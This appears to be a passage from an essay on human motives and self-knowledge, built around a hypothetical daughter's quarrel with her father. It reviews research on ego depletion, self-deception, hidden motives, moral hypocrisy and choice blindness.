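If the daughter had been stopping herself from speaking out since Friday, she might say that by Saturday evening she had no willpower left. For about two decades, many psychologists would have agreed. In 1998, Baumeister and his students proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply of energy, and they called the state of having used some of it ego depletion. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he recalls getting the idea from earlier research, which found that sailors could not watch a sonar screen indefinitely even when their lives depended on it, and that people who tried to diet and quit smoking at once did badly at both.

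In the usual experiment, half of the participants begin with a task that requires self-control and the other half with an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task. An early meta-analysis of 198 such tests found a difference of d = .62, according to *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016). But small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and when other researchers corrected for this, the effect fell close to zero.

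Groups of laboratories then repeated the experiments with new participants. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), by Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, found almost no effect. In a commentary with the same title, published that year, Junhua Dang objected that the replication's first task was too weak. In the original task, participants got used to crossing out every letter *e* and then had to resist the habit under new rules, but the replication left out the step that formed the habit. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) used a task in which participants had to overcome the habit of reading, and found a small effect.

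Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet such objections by asking specialists to propose the tasks. In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out letters, with the habit restored, and then worked on tracing puzzles, some of them impossible, until they gave up. In the other 16, they wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, with or without a ban on words containing *a* or *n*, and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. The most recent of these projects, *Revisiting Ego Depletion* by Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), made the first task much longer. For 30 to 40 minutes, participants had to look away from a signal that naturally draws the eye. They then had to press a key for some signals and hold back for others.

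| Project | Sites | Participants | First task | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | Letter task without the habit | .04 |
| *A Multilab Replication*, 2020 | 12 | 1,775 | Overcoming the habit of reading | .10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | Crossing out letters, or writing with a ban on two letters | .06 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 2,078 | 30 to 40 minutes of controlling eye movements | .31 to .35 |

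The average person in the easier condition does better than about 52 percent of the depleted group at d = .06, and about 63 percent at d = .33.

In 2021, Vohs and colleagues found no clear effect in their main analysis, which excluded 30 percent of participants under rules set in advance. When they included everyone, the effect was .08 and statistically significant. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the project settled nothing. But Vohs and colleagues calculated that their main results were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around .30, the size they had expected.

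Baumeister replies that most failed replications never depleted their participants, so they did not test the theory. The objection is fair in principle, but it fits the 2021 data poorly if depletion comes from effort. The people who had to avoid *a* and *n* found writing far harder than the others did (d = 3.09), yet their later estimates were practically as good (d = .01). The objection fits better if depletion means tiredness, which the tasks raised by only .24. The effect was also larger among people who reported more fatigue, but they reported it after the second task, and some may have felt tired because that task had gone badly.

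The psychologist Michael Inzlicht accepts the 2025 result. But he argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that it concerns ordinary mental tiredness, which researchers had studied for a century, and that it does not restore confidence in the hundreds of older findings from tasks lasting a few minutes. The findings in doubt include studies, cited by Sheeran and Webb, in which, after a brief depleting task, people's intentions to eat or drink less no longer predicted what they consumed. The doubt also extends to research on Finkel's model, because two of the four studies in *Using I³ theory to clarify when dispositional aggressiveness predicts intimate partner violence* rely on depletion to weaken restraint.

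Baumeister thinks the case for ego depletion is now settled, but his view is closer to Inzlicht's than the titles of their papers suggest. Both cite health workers who wash their hands less often as a shift goes on. Baumeister now thinks depleted people are saving their remaining energy rather than running out, because they perform well again when offered a good enough incentive. Inzlicht says tired people become less willing to make an effort but are still able to. So a few minutes of politeness probably did not use up the daughter's self-control. A bad night, a long drive and a day of entertaining might have made restraint seem less worth the effort, though she was still capable of it.

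### Parents and their adult children

Romantic partners and strangers in a laboratory are imperfect stand-ins for a father and daughter, who did not choose each other and may have been quarrelling since she was a child. Sociologists who study such families often describe them in terms of *ambivalence*, meaning strong positive and negative feelings about the same person. On this view, the daughter's affection on Friday and her fury on Saturday can both be lasting parts of the relationship.

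In 2009 the psychologist Kira Birditt and her colleagues published a study of 158 American families, in which a mother, a father and a son or daughter aged 22 to 49 each reported what caused tension between them. Some tensions concerned one person's own affairs, such as money or housekeeping. Others concerned the relationship itself, such as how often they were in touch. Tensions about the relationship were associated with less affection and more ambivalence than tensions about individual matters. The researchers linked their findings to the idea that parents and children want different things from each other at different stages of life. For example, a parent may want closeness when a grown child wants independence.

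A question about her degree seems to concern the daughter's own affairs, but she replies that her father has never taken her work seriously, which turns it into a complaint about their relationship. If she is right about the quarrel, finishing the degree would not end it. The study cannot show whether such complaints reduce affection or whether people who feel less affection find more to complain about.

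### Interference, or a value she had not declared

Someone who regards anger as interference can point out that much of the outburst depended on things the daughter does not care about. She shouted only after her third glass of wine, and none of her views about the wine explain why. Her wish to wound her father was gone by morning, and shouting at him does not suggest that she loves him less. Ellis, in *Love and Anger in Romantic Relationships*, found that anger predicted aggression toward a partner but not commitment, while love predicted commitment but not aggression. *Putting the brakes on aggression toward a romantic partner* complicates this slightly, because in its four studies more committed people were less aggressive when severely provoked, but not when mildly provoked. If her father's question was a mild provocation, her shouting is poor evidence about her commitment to him.

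The opposing view starts from Aristotle's observation that anger responds to an apparent slight. The daughter would not have shouted if a dentist had asked the same question. Her father's question hurt because she cares what he thinks of her, and perhaps because she wants him to treat her as an adult who can decide about her own education. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further, arguing that emotions *are* judgments about what matters to a person's life. If she is right, the daughter's anger was a value judgment, though perhaps a mistaken one, that was missing from the declaration on Thursday.

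ISRA's *How Can We Better Assess Peoples' Motivations for Perpetrating Intimate Partner Aggression?* describes someone who cooks dinner, only for their partner to come home late again and barely say hello. The cook explodes and sarcastically thanks the partner for asking how the cook's day was. According to the article, researchers mostly study the insult and how it might escalate, and give much less attention to the motives behind it. The remark is unkind, but in it the cook also says fairly exactly what they wanted.

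However, what a person gets angry about may not be what caused the anger. People who have sat in traffic for an hour may shout at their children about shoes in the hallway, but this doesn't show that they value tidy hallways. Being hurt by the lack of something also doesn't prove that a person values it. The daughter might wish she did not need her father's approval, much as a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. She might also have carried a resentment she has not recognized.

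It helps to separate what she was angry about from how angry she became and what she did. The wine and the bad night may explain why she shouted instead of sighing, but not why this question hurt when remarks about her haircut did not. If it also hurts when she is sober and rested, and she still thinks on a calm day that her father should trust her to run her own life, then she values being treated as an adult as well as getting along with her parents. An if-then plan might help her express that value without shouting, but it would not remove the conflict.

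Her calm judgment needs some checking too. If people in a cold state underestimate what a hot state was like, she may dismiss on Sunday a slight that she has good reason to mind. Her partner could ask whether she would want her own child to put up with the same question at every visit.

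## Motives that people do not notice or do not admit

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), the American philosopher David Velleman describes a quarrel much like the daughter's. A man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend makes some offhand remarks, the man answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later, the man concludes that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had led him to decide, without noticing, to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his replies sharper.

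If the man is right, he sincerely set out to make peace even though he had already decided to do the opposite. The daughter's partner might wonder whether the daughter, too, arrived on Friday ready to break with her father.

### Did the man end the friendship?

Davidson's account of action seems to cover this case. The man's desires caused his decision, and the decision caused his remarks in the normal way, unlike the case of the climber whose nerves loosened his grip. Velleman accepts this, but he thinks the man could still say that he neither made the decision nor helped carry it out, and that the remarks came from his resentment rather than from him. Velleman concludes that the standard account explains motivated behavior but leaves out what people contribute when they take full part in what they do.

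Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, explains how Velleman fills the gap. An ordinary desire cannot stand in for the person, because people can step back from any ordinary desire and ask whether to act on it. Velleman therefore looks for a motive at work when people step back, and settles on the desire to act in accordance with reasons, by which he means the desire to do what makes sense to oneself. When this desire reinforces another of a person's motives, the resulting act is fully theirs. The man did not know that he had made a decision, so his desire to make sense of himself could not back it.

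Velleman uses a simpler example in *Responses to Critics* (2014). Someone who is crying uncontrollably gets hold of themselves and settles down to have a good cry. They are as hurt as before, but they are now aware of the hurt and think it makes sense to cry. The daughter's shouting could have been like either kind of crying. If she noticed that she was hurt and shouted because that is what hurt people do, the shouting was more fully her own act, although it was no kinder.

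Speaks has two doubts about this solution. First, Velleman may have changed the subject from what makes an act intentional to what makes it an especially good example of an intentional act. Second, he seems to switch between a desire to act for reasons, which nobody can lose and remain an agent, and a desire to act for the *best* reasons, which people can lose and still act. Only the desire to act for the best reasons could settle a choice between two motives that both make sense.

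The British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby rejects the whole approach in *Agency and Alienation*. She accepts that people act because of what they want and believe, but she objects to treating this as a matter of items inside people that cause their bodies to move. She argues that such an account leaves the person out, and that Velleman cannot bring the person back by adding one more item. She calls his extra desire "too little too late". In her view, it is too little because whole human beings act, rather than parts of their minds, and too late because people are already involved in what leads up to their actions.

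Hornsby thinks the man's resentment is his own even though he had not fully acknowledged it. She contrasts it with anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury in which a hand moves against its owner's will. What the man wants helps explain his sharp replies, but nothing the patient wants explains the hand's movements. She allows that people can be more or less wholehearted, self-controlled or aware of what they are doing, but thinks these are differences of degree between people who are all acting. Someone who puts on a coat and buys a newspaper on the way to the bus also shows little self-knowledge, yet nobody thinks a special mental state is missing.

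Hornsby's view seems the better guide to what the man should say to his friend. "It was my resentment speaking" describes how the quarrel felt, but the resentment was still his. Velleman is right, though, that the man could not have weighed his decision against the value of the friendship, because he did not know he had made it. Knowing might have changed what he did.

It is less clear whether he ended the friendship *intentionally*. Lumer (2019) points out in *Unconscious Motives and Actions* that many criteria for intention and responsibility require a conscious decision. Ladner's *Unconscious motives and intentional action* proposes a weaker condition, under which a hidden motive contributes to someone's intention if they would recognize it as their reason if they were self-aware and honest. In one of Ladner's examples, a man says he built a birdhouse because he loves birds. He would not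 have built it without also wanting to get away from his wife and children, but he regards the peace and quiet as a welcome side effect. If he were honest with himself, he would see that this was his main reason.

Ladner contrasts this with an imaginary version of John Wilkes Booth, who kills Abraham Lincoln partly because he unconsciously associates Lincoln with his own father. If this Booth discovered the connection, he would see what had driven him, but he would not regard hatred of his father as a reason to shoot the president. The hatred is therefore a cause of the killing but not part of what he intends. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, similarly argues that people can act from a motive without acting for a reason, because being moved by something is different from treating it as a justification. Velleman would apply this to the birdhouse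 too, since the builder never treated his wish for peace as a justification. Ladner would reply that the builder could have done so, which is enough to make him partly to blame for neglecting his family.

These arguments all assume that the man in Velleman's story has correctly identified his motive. But he worked it out afterward, when he had just lost a friend. He may find it easier to believe that he ended the friendship than that he bungled an attempt to save it. Psychologists have had to look for evidence beyond people's own conclusions about themselves to find out whether they have motives they do not report.

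### Motives in stories and in questionnaires

Psychologists measure some motives by asking people to write stories about a few ambiguous pictures, such as one of two people working in a laboratory. Participants spend about five minutes on each story, and trained scorers then count particular themes. A character who wants to do something well counts toward the need for achievement, one who wants to influence others toward the need for power, and one who wants to be close to others toward the need for affiliation. Psychologists call motives scored this way *implicit* and those that people report in questionnaires *explicit*.

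In 1989 the psychologists David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that implicit and explicit motives are two kinds of motive, not two measures of the same kind. They thought that implicit motives develop from early emotional experience, largely before children can talk, and that people act on them because the activity itself is satisfying. In their view, explicit motives develop later, from what parents and others teach children to value, and social expectations activate them.

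People who score high on one measure are only slightly more likely to score high on the other, which suggests that the two do not capture the same motives. William Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis found an average correlation of .09 between the two measures of achievement. In 2014 Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss found a correlation of about .13 across all three needs, and close to zero for power. At .13, what people say about their motives accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in their stories.

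The measures also predict different things. In a study described by McClelland and his colleagues, students carried beepers, and those whose stories contained more affiliation were more often talking to someone when the beeper went off. Questionnaire scores did not predict this, but they did predict whether students said they preferred doing things with others or alone. In general, implicit motives predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, while explicit motives predict deliberate choices and statements. In a long-term study of managers at the telephone company AT&T, a combination of story scores that included a strong need for power was associated with promotion 16 years later, though not among managers in technical jobs.

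Implicit motives may also affect how people feel about carrying out their intentions. In 1998, Joachim Brunstein and his colleagues found that students felt better when they made progress toward personal goals that fit their implicit motives. Progress toward other goals, which the students had chosen just as freely, did little to improve how they felt.

Critics have long doubted the story method because its scores are not very consistent. Someone who writes about achievement in response to one picture often does not in response to the next. Scores correlate at around .7 when taken a day apart, but at only about .4 when taken a year apart. Defenders reply that a motive may subside once a person has expressed it, so the next story should be different, and that participants who return for a second test often try to write something new. These explanations may be true, but they make it hard to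 say what evidence would show that the method does not work.

Measurement error lowers correlations, so it may account for some of the low correlation between the stories and the questionnaires. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the reliability is .5 for the stories and .8 for the questionnaires, a correlation of .13 becomes .13/√(.5 × .8), or about .21. Error therefore cannot explain why the correlation is so low, unless the reliability of the stories is far below .5.

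The stories and the questionnaires each predict something that the other misses, so their disagreement does not show that the stories contain people's real motives and the questionnaires only what they like to think. The needs are also very broad. If the daughter's stories scored high on power but she said in a questionnaire that she disliked influencing people, her partner would have some reason to doubt her description of herself, but would still not know why she shouted on Saturday.

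### Taking away the excuse

Experimenters can also test for a particular motive by giving people a respectable reason for an action, or taking that reason away, and seeing whether their behavior changes. If people want to do something they are ashamed of, they are likely to do it more often when they can give a respectable reason for it.

In 1979, Melvin Snyder and his colleagues studied people's wish to avoid someone disabled. Each participant chose between two seats, each facing a television and next to another person. Both of these people were working with the researchers, and one wore a metal leg brace. When both televisions showed the same film, 58 percent of participants sat next to the person with the brace. When the films differed, giving participants another possible reason for their choice, only 17 percent did. The researchers varied which film went with which person, so a preference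 for one film cannot explain the result.

If participants had not cared who they sat beside, about half would have chosen each seat in both conditions. The 17 percent suggests that most preferred to avoid the person with the brace, and the 58 percent suggests that they also preferred not to look as if they were doing so. But the groups were small, and some participants must have simply liked the other film, so the experiment does not identify which participants were avoiding the person. It also does not show whether those participants knew they were doing it.

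A 1983 study used the same design to test a motive that people may hide for different reasons. Men were more likely to sit next to an attractive woman if her television showed a different film from the other one. This makes the original result more believable, since the same change in circumstances reduced contact in the original study and increased it in this one, as the two motives would predict.

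### Fair coins and unfair results

In a 1997 experiment, the American psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked each of 20 students to assign two tasks, one to themselves and the other to another participant, who would never know how they had decided. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered no reward. In the instructions, the researchers mentioned that most people thought it fairest to flip a coin, and they supplied one.

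Ten students flipped the coin in private, and nine of them gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would favor at least nine of ten flippers only about 1 percent of the time. Most of the students who didn't flip the coin also took the better task, so flipping it made almost no difference to the other participant. But the students who flipped the coin rated their decision as more moral than those who didn't.

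Batson called this *moral hypocrisy*, meaning the desire to appear moral, to oneself as well as others, while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. The students might have kept flipping until they won, or decided afterward which side meant what. The researchers later labeled the coin to show who would get the better task, but most people who flipped it still favored themselves. When participants sat in front of a mirror, which makes people more likely to compare their behavior with their standards, those who flipped the coin assigned the tasks fairly. This fits the idea that the students had been avoiding that comparison, though very few people took part.

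Batson also considered what he called overpowered integrity, an explanation that does not involve hypocrisy. Perhaps the students sincerely meant to obey the coin, and their resolve gave way only after they lost the flip. In that case they had no hidden motive when they picked up the coin, and their failure was closer to weakness of will. Their behavior after the flip would look the same under either explanation.

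People usually cheat less than they did in Batson's experiments. In 2019 Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people privately flipped a coin, rolled a die or did something similar, and were paid according to what they reported. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a coin, that would mean about 62 percent of people reporting the winning side, compared with the 90 percent in Batson's experiment. But Batson's students could cheat without reporting a false result to anyone, and could tell themselves that they had been fair.

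### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a flattering view of themselves by not finding out what their choices do to others. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in 2007. In the ordinary version of their experiment, participants chose how to divide money with a stranger:

- Option A gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1.
- Option B gave each of them $5.

In the first version, 74 percent of participants gave up a dollar to choose B, which paid the stranger more. In the second version, participants still knew that they would get $6 from A and $5 from B, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, in which case A was better for both. Participants could find out by clicking a button, which was free, but only 56 percent did. When the payments were the same as in the first version, 38 percent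 of participants chose B.

Someone who cares how much the stranger gets should click the button. The experiment suggests that many people choose the fair option because they do not want to be knowingly unfair, and will take the extra dollar if they can avoid knowing what the stranger gets. Some may not have bothered to click. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively, so inertia explains part of the result. Ignorance may also work better as an excuse when people have not actively chosen it.

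The main finding has held up well in a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and her colleagues, which covers 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. When participants could avoid learning how their choices affected others, about 40 percent did so, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenter gave everyone the information. Participants who chose to learn the effects acted altruistically about 7 percentage points more often than those who were given the information without a choice. So some people's concern for others does not depend on being made to learn the consequences.

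The evidence for *self-licensing*, in which people use their own earlier good behavior as an excuse, is much weaker. In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that participants who had first been given a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job would suit a man better. A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies estimated the average effect at d = .31, but when Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for selective publication, their estimates fell to between −.05 and .18. The daughter may have felt on Saturday that her patience on Friday had earned her one sharp reply, but these studies are a poor basis for concluding that she did.

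### How people deceive themselves

Some of Batson's students may have known that they had cheated. Others may have come to believe that they had been fair. This would be self-deception, which means holding a false belief because of a motive rather than the evidence. It is hard to see how anyone could do this deliberately. If the daughter knew that she wanted to hurt her father and set out to convince herself otherwise, she would seem to have to believe both things at once and carry out a plan that could work only if she forgot she was carrying it out.

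Davidson accepted much of this description. His example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has every reason to expect to fail again. This thought is painful, so it moves him to do things that make him believe he will pass, such as dwelling on encouraging signs. He still believes he will probably fail, and that belief sustains the opposite one. To explain how Carlos can avoid putting the two beliefs together, Davidson supposes a boundary in Carlos's mind that shuts out the rule that people should believe whatever all their evidence supports.

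In Mele's view, people are self-deceived if a desire biases how they handle evidence and so leads them to a false belief, when the evidence they have supports the opposite. They need not intend to mislead themselves or ever have believed the truth, so self-deception does not have to resemble deceiving someone else. For example, a man who wants to think that his novel is good remembers the friendly comments, blames the market for the rejections and shows the next draft only to people who liked the last one, and each step can seem sensible to him.

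Mele explains how such a bias can arise by drawing on the psychologist James Friedrich's suggestion that people test beliefs in a way that avoids whichever mistake would be worse for them. Suppose the daughter would feel needless guilt if she rejected the belief "I never wanted a fight" and it was true, and that this would be four times as bad for her as accepting the belief if it was false. She would then minimize her expected harm by accepting it whenever she thinks it at least 20 percent likely. A friend for whom both mistakes were equally bad would want it to be at least 50 percent likely. If the evidence made it 30 percent likely, the daughter would accept it and the friend would reject it, without either of them trying to deceive anyone.

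Velleman answers that a biased belief usually still responds to signs of the truth, however imperfectly. Mele can agree, and the daughter's partner can use this point to judge whether she is merely biased. If she is, clear enough evidence should change her mind. If she makes a new excuse each time the old one fails, and avoids any conversation where the subject could come up, she seems to know what she would learn if she looked into it, so her behavior fits Davidson's account better.

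In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked 38 students to hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could stand. The researchers then told some of them that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. When the students repeated the test after a minute of exercise, most changed their time in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart. Only nine admitted that they had tried to. Davidson could say that the rest were hiding an intention from themselves, and Mele that a wish for good news had changed how much the cold seemed to hurt. Mele's explanation requires fewer assumptions, so it is preferable unless there is evidence that the students also knew what they were doing.

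The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel argued in 2011 that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a false story does not have to remember what is true, keep the story straight or hide their nervousness, as a liar does, and is easier to forgive if the truth comes out. This claim concerns what self-deception is for, so it could be true on either Davidson's account or Mele's.

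The claim is distinctive in predicting that people deceive themselves more when they have someone to convince. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in 2019. Participants took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. These participants became more confident about their real performance before they met the people they had to persuade, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. In a later study at debating competitions, Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi found that debaters' own views moved toward the side the organizers had randomly assigned them.

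One objection is that people are bad at spotting lies. In laboratory tests they are right about 54 percent of the time, slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, so liars would seem to have little need to believe their own lies. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these tests mostly involve strangers who have nothing at stake and cannot ask questions. Families differ in all three respects. The daughter's partner knows her well and asked her directly, so on this theory she would have had more reason to believe on Thursday that she wanted only peace.

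### A theory of hidden motives everywhere

In their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain*, the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue that people have evolved to compete for status, allies and mates without being aware of it, because competing openly breaks social rules. They extend this argument to institutions, claiming that students go to college largely to show employers that they are clever and conscientious, that donors give partly to look generous, and that patients and their families use medicine partly to show that they care for one another.

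Simler and Hanson's argument about medicine relies on an experiment that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran in the 1970s and early 1980s. RAND randomly assigned families to insurance plans that paid for all or only some of their care. People with free care used considerably more of it, but on average they were not much healthier. Simler and Hanson conclude that people must want more from medicine than health. They also point out that anonymous donations are rare, which is surprising if donors want only to help.

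The book's best evidence, like Snyder's experiment, compares what people do with what they would do if the declared motive were their only one. But a difference between the two can have causes other than a hidden motive. Patients usually can't tell which treatments work, so someone who wants only to be healthy could easily use too much medicine, especially when it is free. The RAND result shows that extra care achieved little on average, but it doesn't show that patients wanted something other than health from it.

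Simler and Hanson also infer too readily what a person wants from what a tendency evolved to do. Parents love their children because, in the past, parents who did so left more descendants, but that does not make having descendants a hidden motive for reading a bedtime story. A donor who gives because hungry children upset her is motivated by their hunger, even if people evolved to feel such distress because it made them attractive as allies. To show that she also wants status, one would have to find that she gives less when nobody will hear about it.

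Other critics say that a hidden motive can be made to fit anything. If a man gives in public, he is showing off. If he gives anonymously, he is showing off to the few friends he tells, or to himself. If he gives nothing, he is showing that he does not need anyone's approval. A theory that explains all three choices equally well gains no support from any of them. Simler and Hanson can answer that their theory does predict overall patterns, such as people giving more when others are watching. That helps support claims about people in general, but it helps much less in explaining why a particular man gave.

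### Evidence for a particular hidden motive

The daughter's partner faces this problem in suspecting that she wants her father to admit he has slighted her. Suppose the partner thought this was 20 percent likely before the quarrel. The daughter would have had a 90 percent chance of losing her temper on Saturday if she had the motive, but with the wine and the bad night she would have had a 60 percent chance even without it. By Bayes' theorem, the quarrel raises the partner's estimate only to (.2 × .9)/(.2 × .9 + .8 × .6), or about 27 percent.

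A better test would change the one thing that the motive depends on. Suppose that on the next visit, her father says over breakfast that he has been unfair about her work. At dinner he asks about the degree again, there is as much wine as last time, and she answers him calmly. If a calm answer is four times as likely when she has the motive as when she does not, the partner's estimate rises from 27 percent to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to other cases. An outburst is weak evidence of a hidden motive when tiredness, habit or a misunderstanding could also explain it. The evidence is much stronger if the behavior stops when the person gets what they supposedly wanted, or appears only when they have an excuse, and if someone predicted this in advance.

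Even then, the partner would know that she had the motive but not whether she was aware of it. If she denies the motive even in confidence, and is surprised at how much better she feels after her father's apology, she was probably unaware of it.

Applied here, Ladner's question is whether she would, looking at it honestly, accept the wish for an apology as one of her reasons for shouting. If she would, it belongs in an account of what she was trying to do, alongside the aim of peace she declared on Thursday. But her agreement would not prove that the explanation is true, because people may accept a plausible account of their own behavior from someone they trust even when it is false.

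## How well people know their own reasons

Suppose that on Sunday the daughter tells her partner she shouted because she had slept badly. She has nothing to hide and would be just as comfortable giving another reason. She did sleep badly, and she knows that tired people are short-tempered, so she might well have given this reason even if the bad night had made no difference. People can make this mistake without the motive that self-deception requires, simply because a plausible cause comes to mind when someone asks. Davidson thought people were rarely wrong about their reasons, and since the 1970s psychologists have tried to find out whether he was right.

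### Plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people often explain themselves as the daughter does, by reporting what would normally lead someone to act that way rather than remembering what led them to do it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most disliked were absent. His answer may well be right, since common theories about parties are often right, but a stranger could have guessed the same answer.

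In a well-known experiment, 52 passersby in what looked like a consumer survey judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, perhaps because position, unlike knit, is not a plausible reason for liking a stocking.

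People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how the students rated the film, but 55 percent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. In a much older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Many solved the problem by turning one cord into a pendulum soon after Maier had casually set it swinging. Those who had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless, all said that the twirling had helped them and that the swinging cord had not.

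If people observed their own reasons, they should report them more accurately than outsiders can guess them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and make four judgments about her. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then asked the women how much each detail had influenced each judgment, and asked outsiders who had not seen the file to guess. The table gives the correlations.

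| Judgment | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy toward clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers knew what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence, but people who had never read about her could identify it too. On the other judgments, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Each correlation compares group averages for only five details, so the exact figures are unreliable. Averages can also hide individuals who knew their own reasons well. But the close match between readers and outsiders is hard to explain if the readers were reporting something only they could observe.

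### What the shoppers got wrong

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. An influence can also change a decision without being the main reason for it, so people who named another reason may have been right about what mattered more.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks made a more basic objection in a 2014 critical review of research on unconscious influences. Shoppers tend to inspect items one at a time, usually from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each new pair of stockings with her favorite so far, and switches unless the new pair seems worse. If all four pairs are identical, she will end up with the last one. Position determined the order of her comparisons, but she never considered it, so she is right to deny that she chose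 the stockings for their position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that skeptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that a person could hope to introspect only the process.

If the objection is right, a shopper who said she compared the stockings for quality and found no fault with the last pair may have described her thinking accurately. But if she said the last pair was better made than the others, she was wrong, and she could not have told the interviewer why she had come to think so. Similarly, the daughter may know that her father's question struck her as belittling but not know why it did on Saturday, when the same question had made her laugh on the telephone in March.

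Newell and Shanks also set standards for deciding that someone is unaware of an influence. The researcher has to ask about what actually drove the choice, before the person forgets it, and in enough detail to bring out partial knowledge. Research on a gambling game shows how much the questions matter. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. In 1997, Antoine Bechara and his colleagues reported that players began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions during the game. They found that players who were choosing well could usually say which decks were better, so the players in the 1997 study probably knew more than they were asked about.

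### Defending choices they had not made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden devised a way to detect when individual people give reasons that could not be their own. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then sometimes handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

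Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches, or 13 percent, at the time. If everyone who later claimed to have suspected something is counted, the detection rate was at most 26 percent. Participants noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to look, but not when the two faces were very different rather than fairly alike. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

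Most people explained a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fit only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman gave the smile as a reason. Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the real ones. The group found the same thing with supermarket shoppers, who sampled two jams or two teas and then tasted what they thought was their favorite again. According to *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund, the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

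People have little at stake in judging a stranger's face or a spoonful of jam, so the same group turned to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012). They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half of the participants rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. By the time participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper bearing some of the original statements had stuck to glue on the back of the clipboard, exposing altered versions underneath. Two of the statements they then read aloud meant the opposite of what they had rated. For instance, "forbidden" had become "permitted".

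Participants corrected 44 percent of the reversed principles and 50 percent of the reversed issues, usually by saying that they must have misread the question. But 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unmistakably for the opposite of their original view at least once. Raters who did not know what anyone had marked estimated each person's position from a transcript of their arguments, and these estimates correlated .71 with the reversed ratings. People with more extreme opinions noticed more often, but 31 percent of the reversals at the ends of the scale still went undetected. People who described their moral views as strong were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

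These people may still have had opinions. An answer in one's own handwriting is normally good evidence of what one thinks, so someone who finds an unexpected one may reasonably suppose that they had a point in mind and try to recall it. Most people can also see something on both sides of a question like surveillance. People who have not been tricked may remember their real reasons, but the experiments show that a fluent and confident explanation is no evidence that they do. If the partner misquoted what the daughter said on Thursday, the daughter might defend the misquotation.

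### Judgments that outlast their reasons

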